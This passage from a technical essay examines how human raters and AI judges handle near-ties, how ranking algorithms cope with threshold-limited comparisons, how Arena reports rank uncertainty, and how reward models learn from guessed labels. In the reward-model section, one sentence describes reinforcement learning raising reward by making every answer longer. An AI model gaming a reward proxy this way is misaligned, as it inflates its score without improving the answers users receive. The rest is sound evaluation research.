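When people are willing to choose between two versions of the same model, the versions are easier to compare than their scores would suggest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Users declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. When users did choose, however, the results between versions were more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, as if the difference in their scores were 1.37 times as large.

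Thurstone's law offers an explanation. If two answers share most of their wording, anything that makes one seem better or worse at a given moment tends to affect the other in the same way. The correlation r is then positive, which reduces the noise in the comparison. A reader of the two sleep answers, for example, can ignore everything except the advice about coffee. For two versions of the same model, a multiplier of 1.37 lowers the Bradley–Terry model's 75% threshold from a score difference of 1.10 to about 0.80. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the multiplier falls to 1.21 when Bakshi and colleagues include all ties and to about 1.24 in a smaller, more recent dataset. A threshold measured on unrelated answers may still be too high for a developer comparing a model with its next version.

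#### Expertise

The clearest evidence on expertise comes from a different task, telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell the difference. People who said they knew more about the subject did better, but the correlation of 0.35 explains only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators were right 87.6% of the time on about 9,000 examples in several languages.

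The two studies used different texts and models, so we can't attribute the contrast between their results to expertise alone. Recognising a machine's style is also a different skill from judging which of two answers is better. Still, trained readers can reliably use cues that most readers miss, and experts can probably also detect many errors in medical or legal answers that most readers would overlook.

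Giving people tools to test outputs doesn't necessarily make close votes rare. Lee studied a site where users compare programs written by AI models and can run the code before voting. For 41% of model pairs, the winner got at most 60% of the decisive votes. The figure was 17.6% for well-sampled pairs on Arena and 14.2% for AI-generated images. The models and users differed between the sites, so running the code may still have helped users tell the programs apart.

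#### Time

Broukhim and colleagues found that raters of text spent an average of 79 seconds on each pair and got faster over time, while their average scores stayed the same. A steady average doesn't show that they were still discriminating equally well, because giving every answer a 70 would also produce one. In one follow-up condition, 22 raters heard the whole conversation in a single synthetic voice. The faster half's scores showed no consistent difference between answers. The slower half named winners with an average gap of 19.6 points, close to the 19.0 from the main audio group on the same prompts.

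This analysis can't show that haste caused the problem, because it had so few raters and Broukhim and colleagues thought of it only after seeing the data. Raters who had already lost interest may have worked faster as a result. The analysis does suggest that a developer should check whether annotators' scores separate the answers at all before concluding that the answers are close.

#### Format, length and order

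Panels that read the answers and panels that heard them picked the same winner for only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Agreement was higher when both panels had a strong preference. The average gap in scores was also smaller for audio, and the choice of pairs can't explain this because both groups judged the same ones. The smaller gap could mean that listeners need less of a difference to name a winner, or that they use a narrower part of the slider. On one set of 30 prompts, a more expressive voice increased the average gap from 29.3 to 36.7 points, compared with 41.4 for text, so part of the effect seems to come from how flat the original voice was.

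The length and order of answers can change which one raters prefer without changing how small a difference they can detect. Raters gave longer answers higher scores in both formats, and the effect was about 40% larger in text. They also scored the second answer they saw or heard about 2.6 points higher than the first. That is nearly as large as the average difference between answers they called a tie, so order alone could decide which answer in such a close pair scores higher.

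## Do AI judges show the same intransitive indifference?

AI judges often show intransitive indifference too, and part of the reason is the way developers collect their verdicts.

### How swapping the order creates a threshold

Language models that compare two answers often favour whichever is shown first, or whichever is shown second, regardless of content. To cancel this position bias, developers usually show an AI judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. They count an answer as the winner if the judge picks it both times, and record a tie if the judge switches answers.

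This procedure creates a threshold even in a judge that detects every difference. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus b to whichever answer comes first, then picks the higher total. An answer then wins in both positions only if its latent value is higher by more than b, which is the semiorder rule with b in place of δ. Outputs A, B and C from the earlier sections have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. With a bonus of 1, A beats B by 1 to 0.6 when A comes first, and B beats A by 1.6 to 0 when B comes first, so the pair counts as a tie. B and C tie in the same way. But C beats A in either order, by 2.2 to 0 when C comes first and by 1.2 to 1 when A does.

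Randomness blurs the cutoff. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, A leads by s, the position bonus adds b to the score of the answer in first place, and the two verdicts are independent. Then

P(A wins both times) = σ(s + b) · σ(s − b) = e^s / (e^s + e^−s + e^b + e^−b)

This is Davidson's model of ties, with the score difference doubled and ν equal to e^b + e^−b. Without position bias, two equal answers tie half the time, because two random picks disagree half the time. With a bonus of 2, they tie 79% of the time.

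Such ties are common. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of search results whose relevance grades were known, and about 24% to 45% of pairs ended in a tie because the second verdict reversed the first. When a judge named the same winner twice, it was right at least 85% of the time.

### What TrustJudge counts as an error

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, used the swap procedure as a baseline and looked for two kinds of violation:

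- Circular: A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C. Despite the name, this includes cases where A and C tie.
- Inequality: A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie.

An inequality violation is intransitive indifference. With Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.22% of sets of five answers contained at least one violation of either kind. TrustJudge's tie-breaking reduced this to 4.40%, and reduced the rate for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B from 54.69% to 17.76%. A set of five contains ten triples, and one triple with a violation is enough to count the whole set, so the 15.22% could come from as few as 1.5% of triples.

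By this measure, a perfect threshold judge fails on outputs A to E, even though its ten verdicts are enough to recover their full order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly counts how many verdicts would have to change to produce a weak order, and the judge would get an error score of 2 on these outputs.

TrustJudge's main method of breaking ties uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible verdict. Suppose that with A first, the judge gives A 0.90, B 0.08 and a tie 0.02, and that with B first, it gives A 0.40, B 0.55 and a tie 0.05. The most likely verdict changes from A to B, so the baseline records a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives A 1.30, B 0.63 and a tie 0.07, so A wins. An alternative method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The developer gives the judge the two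 answers in both orders and keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity.

### Does breaking a tie add information?

The fall in violations doesn't settle this, because arbitrary tie-breaking would also cause a large fall. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A, a developer who tossed a coin for each tie would get a cycle a quarter of the time, as happens with a judge who guesses. Coin tosses would therefore remove three quarters of the inequality violations. TrustJudge's reduction was 71%, although that figure is for sets of five answers, not triples.

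Breaking ties with coin flips would also create new cycles among triples in which all three pairs had tied. A fixed rule unrelated to quality, such as alphabetical order, would avoid these new cycles and remove five sixths of the inequality violations on average. The remaining cycles would be the kind that Tversky's lexicographic semiorder produces, with alphabetical order in place of style.

Accuracy is a better test, but Wang and colleagues counted a tie as wrong whenever one answer was better. Breaking those ties with coin flips would turn about half of those errors into correct answers, so the 70B model's rise from 80.42% to 81.61% is not evidence of added information either. They also argue mathematically that the perplexity method makes the decision less uncertain, but flipping a coin would also do that.

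The best evidence that ties hide information comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). They gave half a point for a tie, so breaking ties at random would gain nothing on average. On 2,985 pairs with a known better answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% when they took its most likely verdict for each order of the answers and then combined the two verdicts, but 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. Tied marks also hid information. When GPT-4o's most likely mark out of nine was the same for both answers, comparing its probability-weighted average marks was 72% accurate.

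Some ties therefore hide a preference that a developer can recover. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar gain from asking the judge to compare answers directly instead of scoring them separately, which cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised effective accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. However, the same methods will also pick a winner between two equally good answers, and the probabilities may then reflect only a bias toward longer answers or certain phrases.

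### Judges with limited resolution

Brocai and Becker argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) that much of this inconsistency is what a judge with limited resolution should produce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two texts' scores differ by 0.2, the expected verdict is only 1.2 times as likely as the opposite one, so a reversal is weak evidence of error. If the scores differ by 3, the expected verdict is 20 times as likely, and a reversal suggests a real error. Intransitive indifference can therefore be a correct result.

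Six small models compared 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays, which people had marked from 1 to 6. Each model judged every pair in both orders. No model produced a cycle on either corpus. In between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples, a model judged A tied with B and B tied with C, but had a clear preference between A and C.

That pattern alone is weak evidence of a threshold, because any judge that ties often will produce it. A more informative pattern is one in which A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C, because a fixed threshold rules it out. GPT-5.4-nano reversed 22% of its verdicts on the school texts. The next table compares its results with those expected from two imaginary judges that tie equally often.

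| Pattern | GPT-5.4-nano | Correct order, but ties at random | Every verdict random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.0% | 0% | 12% |
| A beats B, B beats C, A~C | 0.8% | 13% | 20% |
| A~B, B~C, A≁C | 9.9% | 11% | 11% |

The three judges barely differ in the bottom row, but they do differ in the middle row. GPT-5.4-nano's ties must fall mostly on close pairs, as expected of a judge with a threshold. The middle pattern appeared in 4.9% of triples for GPT-5.4-nano on the essays, and in less than 1% for each of the other 11 combinations of judge and corpus.

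The reversals also look more like a position bonus than noise. Noise would favour each position about equally, but in 10 of the 12 combinations at least 86% of reversals favoured the same position. Both exceptions involved GPT-5.4-nano, so noise may explain its 4.9%. These judges may detect a difference but give more weight to position, unlike an annotator who notices no difference.

The absence of cycles is limited evidence that the judges' preferences are consistent. The published percentages fit samples of about 240 triples per corpus, and a judge that produced one cycle in every 200 triples would have about a 30% chance of showing none in a sample that size. The swap procedure also suppresses cycles. A judge that guesses among three equal answers forms a cycle in a quarter of triples if it judges each pair once, but in only 3% if a win requires the same verdict in both orders.

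Brocai and Becker also compared each judge's ranking of the texts with the human ranking. The only measure that had a statistically significant correlation with ranking accuracy was consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart (0.90). The correlations were 0.25 for consistency on the closest quarter, 0.56 for overall consistency and −0.61 for intransitivity. Gemma-3-4B reversed 78% of its verdicts on the school texts, yet its ranking was not significantly worse than GPT-5.4-nano's.

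With only 12 data points, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and −0.61 is not small. Brocai and Becker chose small models because larger ones score near the maximum on these texts, so the results may not hold for the strongest judges.

### Non-transitivity as a defect

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by contrast, count intransitive indifference as a failure, along with cycles. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare models' answers to 805 instructions, and averaged its probability of preferring each answer over both orders of presentation. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. For three models of similar ability, the verdicts were non-transitive on 8.45% of instructions with this tie band and 2.86% without it. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the figures were 20.87% and 1.99%. The tie band,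 which is itself a threshold, therefore produced most of the violations.

Exact ties are rare without the band, so the remaining 2.86%, or 23 instructions, must be almost entirely strict cycles, which a fixed threshold can't explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria may work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality. But in 22 of the 23 cases, at least one of the three preferences reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. Only one of the 217 instructions with three stable preferences produced a violation, which is compatible with Brocai and Becker's finding of none.

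Xu and colleagues also report that letting the judge declare ties made its preferences less transitive. They tested this with prompts that made the judge write out its reasoning before judging, and the effect depended on how they counted.

| Prompt | Violations without the band | Violations with the band |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 153 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 92 | 144 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 52 | 177 |
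| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 139 | 193 |

Without the band, the tie option at least roughly doubled the violations. With the band, violations fell slightly under one prompt and rose slightly under the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge declares a tie to avoid looking for subtle differences, but a judge with a real discrimination threshold would also show more violations once it could report near-ties.

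### What would decide between the two readings

Repeating the same question can show whether a judge's violations come from a threshold or a defect, which counting them can't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) did this ten times for each order of 80 pairs of answers, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unanimous on 76% to 82% of pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 92.5%. Position explains a verdict that changes only when the order does, and noise explains verdicts that vary within one order.

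Repeated forced choices also allow a test for real cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a model in which a judge has one fixed order and follows it on every pair with at least some minimum probability, set at 50% or higher. This model fits a judge that is merely noisy, but no order makes it fit a judge that reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Developers also need pairs of answers whose difference in quality they know from another source. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers differ only in how they display citations, as possibly reasonable when the pair is borderline, and as lost resolution when the gap is moderate. If a judge has a threshold, its ties should become rare as the gap grows. Frequent ties on wide gaps would suggest that the judge is defective, as would a stable pattern in which A beats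 B and B beats C, but A ties with C.

### Do AI judges see finer differences than people?

There is little direct evidence, because a fair comparison needs the same pairs, the same question and a standard that doesn't depend on either judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges spread quality over a wider range than people did on nearly every task, typically up to 2.5 times as wide for text. A wider range doesn't mean a smaller threshold, because doubling every score would double the errors along with the range.

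People and AI judges may also find different pairs difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between human and AI quality estimates for 1,600 summaries, but the two groups barely agreed on which summaries were hard to judge. An AI judge could therefore separate some pairs that people call equal and miss differences that people find obvious.

Human verdicts are least useful for checking an AI judge on pairs that people call equal, which are the pairs that matter most for this question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs equally good and agreed with an AI judge's ranking on 41 of the other 57. If the AI judge also ranks the 39 tied pairs, the human verdicts can't show whether the differences it finds are real. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference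 Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), three experts sorted 1,000 answers into clusters of equal quality. Their clusters matched automatic labels of "equal" and "unequal" on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. But sorting answers into clusters forces ties to be transitive, so this check can't detect intransitive indifference.

Planting flaws avoids the problem because the researcher knows which version is worse. *MAWILE* (2026) describes a tool that degrades answers in controlled ways and records whether an AI judge notices. Giving people the same pairs as forced choices would produce psychometric functions for both people and the AI judge on one scale, such as the number of errors added. This would measure sensitivity to those flaws, but a sensitive judge may still apply the wrong standard. Asking the judge to explain its verdict is a weaker check, since Wu found that AI judges, too, can accept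 a choice they did not make.

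## How accurate a ranking can be built from judgments with a threshold?

When developers force a judge to choose between two outputs, the judge sometimes can't tell them apart, and the dataset doesn't show which answers these are. In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2018) worked out how much such answers can distort a ranking. In their model, the judge always picks the better output if the gap in quality is more than δ. If the gap is δ or less, the judge may pick either one.

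The model doesn't assign probabilities to the judge's choices in near-ties. The judge might toss a coin, prefer longer answers, or happen to make the choices that hurt the ranking most. A guarantee that holds in the worst case holds for all of these judges. Ajtai and colleagues measure error in multiples of the threshold δ. A ranking has an error of at most kδ if no output is more than kδ worse than one ranked below it. For a method that picks a single output, the error is how much worse that output can be than the best one.

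### How small mistakes add up

Bubble sort orders a list by comparing each item with the next, swapping any pair in the wrong order, and repeating until a pass makes no swaps. Suppose a developer uses it to rank the ten versions of the sleep advice, starting with the worst at the top, and each version is exactly δ better than the one above it. Every comparison is then a near-tie, so the judge may approve the existing order all nine times. If so, the sort stops after one pass with the list in reverse order, and the version in first place is 9δ worse than the one in last. For n outputs, the error is (n − 1)δ.

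Knockout tournaments do better, but their errors still grow with the number of outputs. With 1,024 outputs there are ten rounds, and each can add up to δ to the error, so the winner may be 10δ below the best. A developer could also hold one output, compare it with each of the others in random order, and keep the winner each time. Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators*, proved that even with the random order, the loss can exceed any fixed number of thresholds with a probability close to 1 if the set is large enough.

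### Counting wins in a full round robin

A safer method is to compare every pair and rank the outputs by their number of wins. Its error is at most 2δ, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose x is more than 2δ better than y.
2. Take any output z that y beats. The judge may have been wrong about y and z, but only if they were within δ of each other, so z is at most δ better than y.
3. x is therefore more than δ better than z, and the judge must have picked x over z.
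4. So x beats everything that y beats. It also beats y itself, which gives it at least one more win than y.

An output therefore never ranks level with or above another that is more than 2δ better. The developer doesn't need to know δ to get this guarantee.

No deterministic method, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee that the output it selects is less than 2δ below the best. Suppose the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Each output has one win and one loss, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer any of them. If the method selects A, the values could be 0 for A, δ for B and 2δ for C. The judge would then be right about C and A, and the other two pairs would be near-ties. The same argument works for B and C, so whichever output the method selects may be 2δ below the best.

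Choosing at random helps only a little, because a random pick from these three outputs is still the worst one a third of the time. Acharya and colleagues extend the example to any odd number of outputs, with one output at 2δ, half of the rest at δ and the other half at 0. The judge can decide the near-ties so that every output has the same number of wins. If the set is large, any method will then select one of the worst outputs almost half the time.

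### The same guarantee with fewer comparisons

A full round robin of 100 outputs takes 4,950 comparisons. Ajtai and colleagues' 2-MaxFind algorithm picks one output with the same 2δ guarantee in fewer comparisons. For n outputs, let s be the square root of n, rounded up.

1. Make all n outputs candidates.
2. If more than s candidates remain, choose any s of them and compare every pair in this group. Call the output with the most wins x.
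3. Compare x with all the other candidates and eliminate every one that loses to it. Then return to step 2.
4. When s or fewer candidates remain, compare every pair and select the output with the most wins.

If the best output survives to step 4, the final round robin selects an output within 2δ of it. If some output x eliminates the best output before then, x must be within δ of it. Any output more than 2δ below the best is then more than δ below x, so x eliminates it in the same round. All the remaining outputs are within 2δ of the best, so the winner is too.

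The method needs at most 2n^(3/2) comparisons, or 2,000 for 100 outputs. A closer count for that case gives 1,710, because the top output in a group of ten must win at least five of its nine comparisons. Each round therefore eliminates at least five candidates, and there are at most 18 rounds before the final one. The method needs far fewer comparisons when there are few near-ties. If the judge is right about every pair, the best of ten random outputs usually eliminates most of the other 90, and the search typically takes fewer than 250 comparisons. The advantage over a full round robin grows with the size of the set. For 10,000 outputs, the limit is 2 million comparisons, while a full round robin takes about 50 million.

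### Trading accuracy for cost

A developer who accepts a larger error can use still fewer comparisons. The next table shows how the number grows with n, ignoring constant factors. The minimum applies to every deterministic method.

| Guaranteed error | Finding the best: known method | Finding the best: proven minimum | Ranking all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2δ | n^(3/2) | n^(4/3) | n^(3/2) |
| 3δ | n^(6/5) | n^(8/7) | n^(5/4) |
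| 4δ | n^(12/11) | n^(16/15) | n^(9/8) |

To prove the minimums, Ajtai and colleagues imagine a judge who always prefers the output with fewer wins so far, so no output can build up a convincing record without a great many comparisons. If the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n, the error must grow very slowly, roughly as log log n.

These exponents matter only for very large sets. The proven limit for an error of 3δ is 54n^(6/5) comparisons, which is lower than 2-MaxFind's 2n^(3/2) only above about 59,000 outputs. Ajtai and colleagues say they made only a modest effort to reduce such constants.

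The gap in the top row between the known method and the proven minimum has been open for over two decades. Finding an output within 2δ of the best is equivalent to a problem about tournaments, in which a "king" is a player who beats every other player either directly or through someone they have beaten. An output that beats another can be at most δ worse than it, so a king can be at most 2δ worse than the best output. Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande (2026), in *A King for Almost Everyone*, proved that about n^(4/3) comparisons are enough to find an output that beats 99% of the others directly or through one other output, or any other fixed share below 100%. The remaining 1% may include all the best outputs, so this result doesn't guarantee a developer an output within 2δ of the best.

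### Adding randomness

These minimums don't apply to methods that make random choices, because the worst-case judge can't prepare for choices that haven't been made yet. Ajtai and colleagues describe a random method with an error of at most 3δ, except with a very small probability, in which the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n. Before each round, the developer sets aside a random sample of the outputs. The developer then divides the outputs into small random groups, compares every pair within each group, and keeps the outputs with few losses.

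If many outputs are within δ of the best, the sample will probably contain one of them. If only a few are, the best output will rarely meet enough of them in its group to be eliminated. Either way, the set-aside outputs and the last survivors almost certainly include one within δ of the best, and a final round robin among them adds at most 2δ to the error. The proof uses groups of at least 46, so the method doesn't help with 100 outputs.

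Acharya and colleagues later reduced the error to 2δ with a similar number of comparisons, answering a question that Ajtai and colleagues had left open. They also distinguish judges whose answers for every pair are fixed before the comparisons begin from judges whose answers can depend on earlier comparisons. With a fixed judge, the developer can use a very simple method, which is to pick an output at random, compare it with all the others, keep only those that beat it, and repeat until none do. This always gives an output within 2δ of the best and takes fewer than 2n comparisons on average for n outputs, or under 200 for 100 outputs. A judge whose answers can change may make every chosen output lose to all the rest, even if they are all equally good, and the developer then ends up comparing every pair.

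An AI judge is of the fixed kind if it sees each pair in a fresh conversation and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. People may not be, because their standards can shift with the pairs they have just seen, as Jastrow's confidence did.

### Working in batches

Developers often send comparisons to annotators in batches and wait for the results of one batch before planning the next. A full round robin fits in a single batch, whereas 2-MaxFind could need up to 37 batches for 100 outputs.

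Trevisan (2023), in *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons*, showed how to rank outputs in d batches with an error of at most 2dδ. Using more batches reduces the number of comparisons but raises this limit. The method is meant for very large sets. For 100 outputs in nine batches, the simpler of Trevisan's two bounds allows an error of 18δ and more than 19,000 comparisons. A single round robin would need only one batch and fewer comparisons, and would guarantee a smaller error.

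When comparisons are made in batches, finding only the best output is easier than ranking all of them. Trevisan cites a randomised method by Gopi and colleagues that has an error of at most 3δ with 90% probability. With two batches, the number of comparisons it needs grows as n^(4/3). For 1,000 outputs, that is 10,000 comparisons before constant factors, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. *Statistical Inference in the Differential Privacy Model* (2021) proves that no two-batch method can improve on that growth rate, however many thresholds of error the developer accepts.

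### What an honest tie is worth

All these results are for a judge who must name a winner. If the judge instead declares a tie whenever the gap is δ or less, the single pass described earlier for semiorders ends with an output that no other output beats, so that output is within δ of the best. The pass takes 99 comparisons for 100 outputs.

| Method for 100 outputs | Comparisons | Largest possible error |
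|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, full round robin | 4,950 | 2δ |
| Forced choice, 2-MaxFind | up to 2,000 | 2δ |
| Honest ties, single pass | 99 | δ |

In the three-way cycle, for example, a judge who could report ties would say only that C beats A, which rules out the worst output. Forcing the judge to choose adds two false wins that cancel out the true one.

Ties also help with a full ranking. For the five outputs A to E, with values from 0 to 2.4 and a threshold of 1, wins minus losses gave the correct order. If the judge has to choose, and gets every neighbouring pair right except D and E, D has four wins and E has three, so D wrongly takes first place. With honest ties, ranking by wins minus losses can leave two outputs level but never reverses them. Trevisan says that existing algorithms would work well if the developer could avoid comparing outputs that are too close, but that the forced-choice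 model doesn't reveal which pairs those are. Giving the judge a tie button can identify those pairs.

The advantage depends on annotators reporting a tie only when they can't tell the outputs apart. An annotator who calls any difference under 3δ a tie can leave the developer with an output 3δ below the best, which is worse than the forced-choice guarantee. Annotators who press "same" to save effort could do even more harm. Recording a tie also loses whatever information a guess would have contained.

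A good compromise for annotation is to require a choice and then ask how sure the annotator is, as Peirce and Jastrow did. The developer can treat unsure answers as ties when searching for the best output, but pool them as weak evidence when many people judge the same pair. If annotators can give only a forced choice, cycles are worth recording, because any three outputs in a cycle must lie within 2δ of each other.

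### Leaderboards of closely matched models

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard from 9.2 million votes. The top ten were within 26 points of each other. On Arena's scale, as in chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

Scores are easiest to interpret in the version of the leaderboard where Arena leaves out tied votes. In a snapshot from the same month, the leader was 3 points ahead of the second model and 36 ahead of the tenth, so it would be expected to win about 50.4% and 55% of decisive votes against them. Detecting the 3-point lead directly would take more than 100,000 votes between the top two models, but the leader had only 3,309 decisive votes against all its opponents combined. A single decisive vote has a 75% chance of favouring the leader only when the other model is about 191 points lower, at around 190th place.

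Equally strong models can give very different answers, so users may still be able to tell them apart. If one model were slightly better, it would produce the visibly better answer slightly more often, even if every voter had the same sharp threshold. With enough votes, a ranking can therefore reveal average differences between models that are far below the threshold for a single pair of answers, provided that voters' errors cancel out.

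### What more votes can fix

Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's by an average of 0.1δ, and the gap is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2δ. Then A's answer is visibly better on 33% of prompts and B's on 29%. The other 38% are near-ties, and the outcome depends on how voters handle them.

| How voters handle near-ties | Votes for A | Votes for B | Ties |
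|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a tie | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Guess | 52% | 48% | none |
| Choose the longer answer, which is always B's | 33% | 67% | none |

Guessing adds random noise, which more votes can overcome. By the usual approximation, a developer needs about 6,300 votes to detect A's lead when voters guess, and about 3,900, including ties, when they declare ties honestly. If guesses are somewhat better than chance, as Peirce and Jastrow's were, the gap between these counts will be smaller, and forced choice may even need fewer votes.

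In the bottom row, every voter makes the same error, and B wins by two to one however many votes the developer collects. A weaker bias can also erase A's lead, since B draws level if it gets 55% of the near-ties. In a forced choice, A is certain to stay ahead, however voters settle near-ties, only if it is visibly better on more than half of all prompts. If 30% of prompts produced near-ties, A would need to win at least 71% of the rest, and models near the top of a leaderboard are much more closely matched than that.

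Arena has had to deal with both kinds of error. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. It leaves out skipped votes from these chats, so every vote it counts is a choice of A or B. The extra votes narrowed the confidence intervals, but they also showed a bias towards the model on the left and another towards models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. This works only for biases that someone has thought to look for and that can be detected in the data. It is also hard to know how much to correct, because a model from the same company might continue the conversation better, and removing its whole advantage would then remove a real difference in quality.

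### How to report ranks

A list numbered from 1 to 427 doesn't show how uncertain each rank is. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends giving confidence intervals for ranks rather than only for scores. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one more than the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

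The spreads are often wide. In a November snapshot of Arena's full leaderboard, the model in 10th place could have been anywhere from 4th to 21st. The model in 24th, which had fewer than 4,000 votes, could have been from 9th to 50th. A wide spread may mean that a model is close to its rivals or just that it has few votes, so a leaderboard should also show the number of votes.

Overlapping score intervals produce intransitive indifference among the models. In the same snapshot, the leader's interval ran from 1516 to 1536, the third model's from 1505 to 1517 and the fourth's from 1501 to 1513. The third model overlaps with both of the others, but the leader is clearly ahead of the fourth. Putting overlapping models into shared tiers would hide that difference. Arena's rule, that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, also hides it. The leader's spread is 1 to 3 and the fourth model's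 is 3 to 10, so they count as tied although their score intervals don't overlap.

For any particular pair, it's better to look at the difference in scores. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. Requiring that their separate intervals not overlap can be too cautious. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), Anand, Sankar and colleagues ranked seven text-to-speech systems from over 120,000 comparisons and put two in joint second place, with scores of 1056.28 ± 2 and 1050.83 ± 3. If the two errors are roughly independent, the difference of 5.45 points has an uncertainty of only about 3.6, so a direct test would probably have separated them. However, testing all 90,951 pairs of 427 models requires wider intervals to avoid thousands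 of false findings.

A high correlation between two rankings doesn't show that close systems are in the right order either. Anand and colleagues called a ranking stable when its rank correlation with the final one reached 0.95, which took about 100 raters for seven systems and 200 for five. Swapping two neighbours among seven systems leaves a correlation of 0.96, so a "stable" ranking could have the wrong winner. Among five systems, one swap lowers it to 0.90, which may be why the smaller set needed more raters.

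Many readers only want to know whether a model is among the best few. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) proposes labelling each model as certainly in the top K, certainly outside it, or unresolved. "Unresolved" is better than "tied" because it doesn't suggest that the models are equal. But these intervals and labels account only for random error. A leaderboard that uses forced choices should therefore also collect confidence ratings on a sample of votes, and report which places would change if all the unsure votes were reversed.

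## What does a reward model learn from near-ties?

A leaderboard can collect thousands of votes on the same two models, but a reward model usually gets only one label for each pair of answers. If the pair is a near-tie, the reward model may be trained on a guess.

### One label on a near-tie

Suppose an annotator has chosen "after lunch" over "late in the day". Write Δ for the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The usual training loss is

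loss = −log σ(Δ)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. To reduce the loss, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The strength of this push is 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model had given to the opposite verdict.

| Score difference Δ before the label | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the model strongly prefers the rejected answer) | 3.05 | 0.95 |
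| 0 (the model scores them equally) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 (the model strongly prefers the chosen answer) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A label on a pair that the model scores equally therefore produces a gradient about ten times as large as a label on a clear pair that the model already gets right. The gradient never reaches zero, because the loss keeps shrinking as Δ grows, so a single guessed label would drive the two scores apart without limit if nothing opposed it. In practice, training stops early and other labels affect the same parameters.

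A guess between two answers affects the scores of other answers more when the two have less in common. The sleep answers share almost all their words, so raising one score and lowering the other mostly cancels out, and little changes except the value of one phrase about coffee. A blunt answer and a warm answer of equal quality share much less, so a guess between them changes how the model scores bluntness in general.

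### Coin flips and consistent cues

If many annotators guess on the same pair, about half of the labels will favour each response, and their effects balance when Δ is zero, which is close to the right result for a near-tie. With only ten guesses, the split will be 7–3 or more uneven about a third of the time, and a 7–3 split fits a Δ of 0.85. With one label per pair, the guesses can only cancel across different pairs. This works for any feature that doesn't influence the guesses. For example, labels that favour warmth in some pairs will tend to offset labels that favour bluntness in others.

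The effect of a cue that annotators follow consistently doesn't average out across comparisons. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equal and one is 50 words longer, 55% of annotators choose the longer one. The best-fitting scores put the longer answer 0.2 points ahead. If the reward model treats length as a linear feature, 500 extra words add 2.0 points, as much as an improvement that 88% of annotators would choose. Reinforcement learning can then increase the reward by making every answer longer.

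Annotators may never have wanted better style to make up for lower accuracy. Under Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, a judge considers style only when no difference in accuracy is visible. A reward model adds accuracy and style into one score, so a style preference that annotators used only to break ties can outweigh a visible error.

### Wu's corrupted labels

To test how much label error a reward model can tolerate, Wu reversed some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and left the test labels unchanged. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. The main measure was the reward margin, the average score difference between the chosen and rejected answers in 8,552 test pairs.

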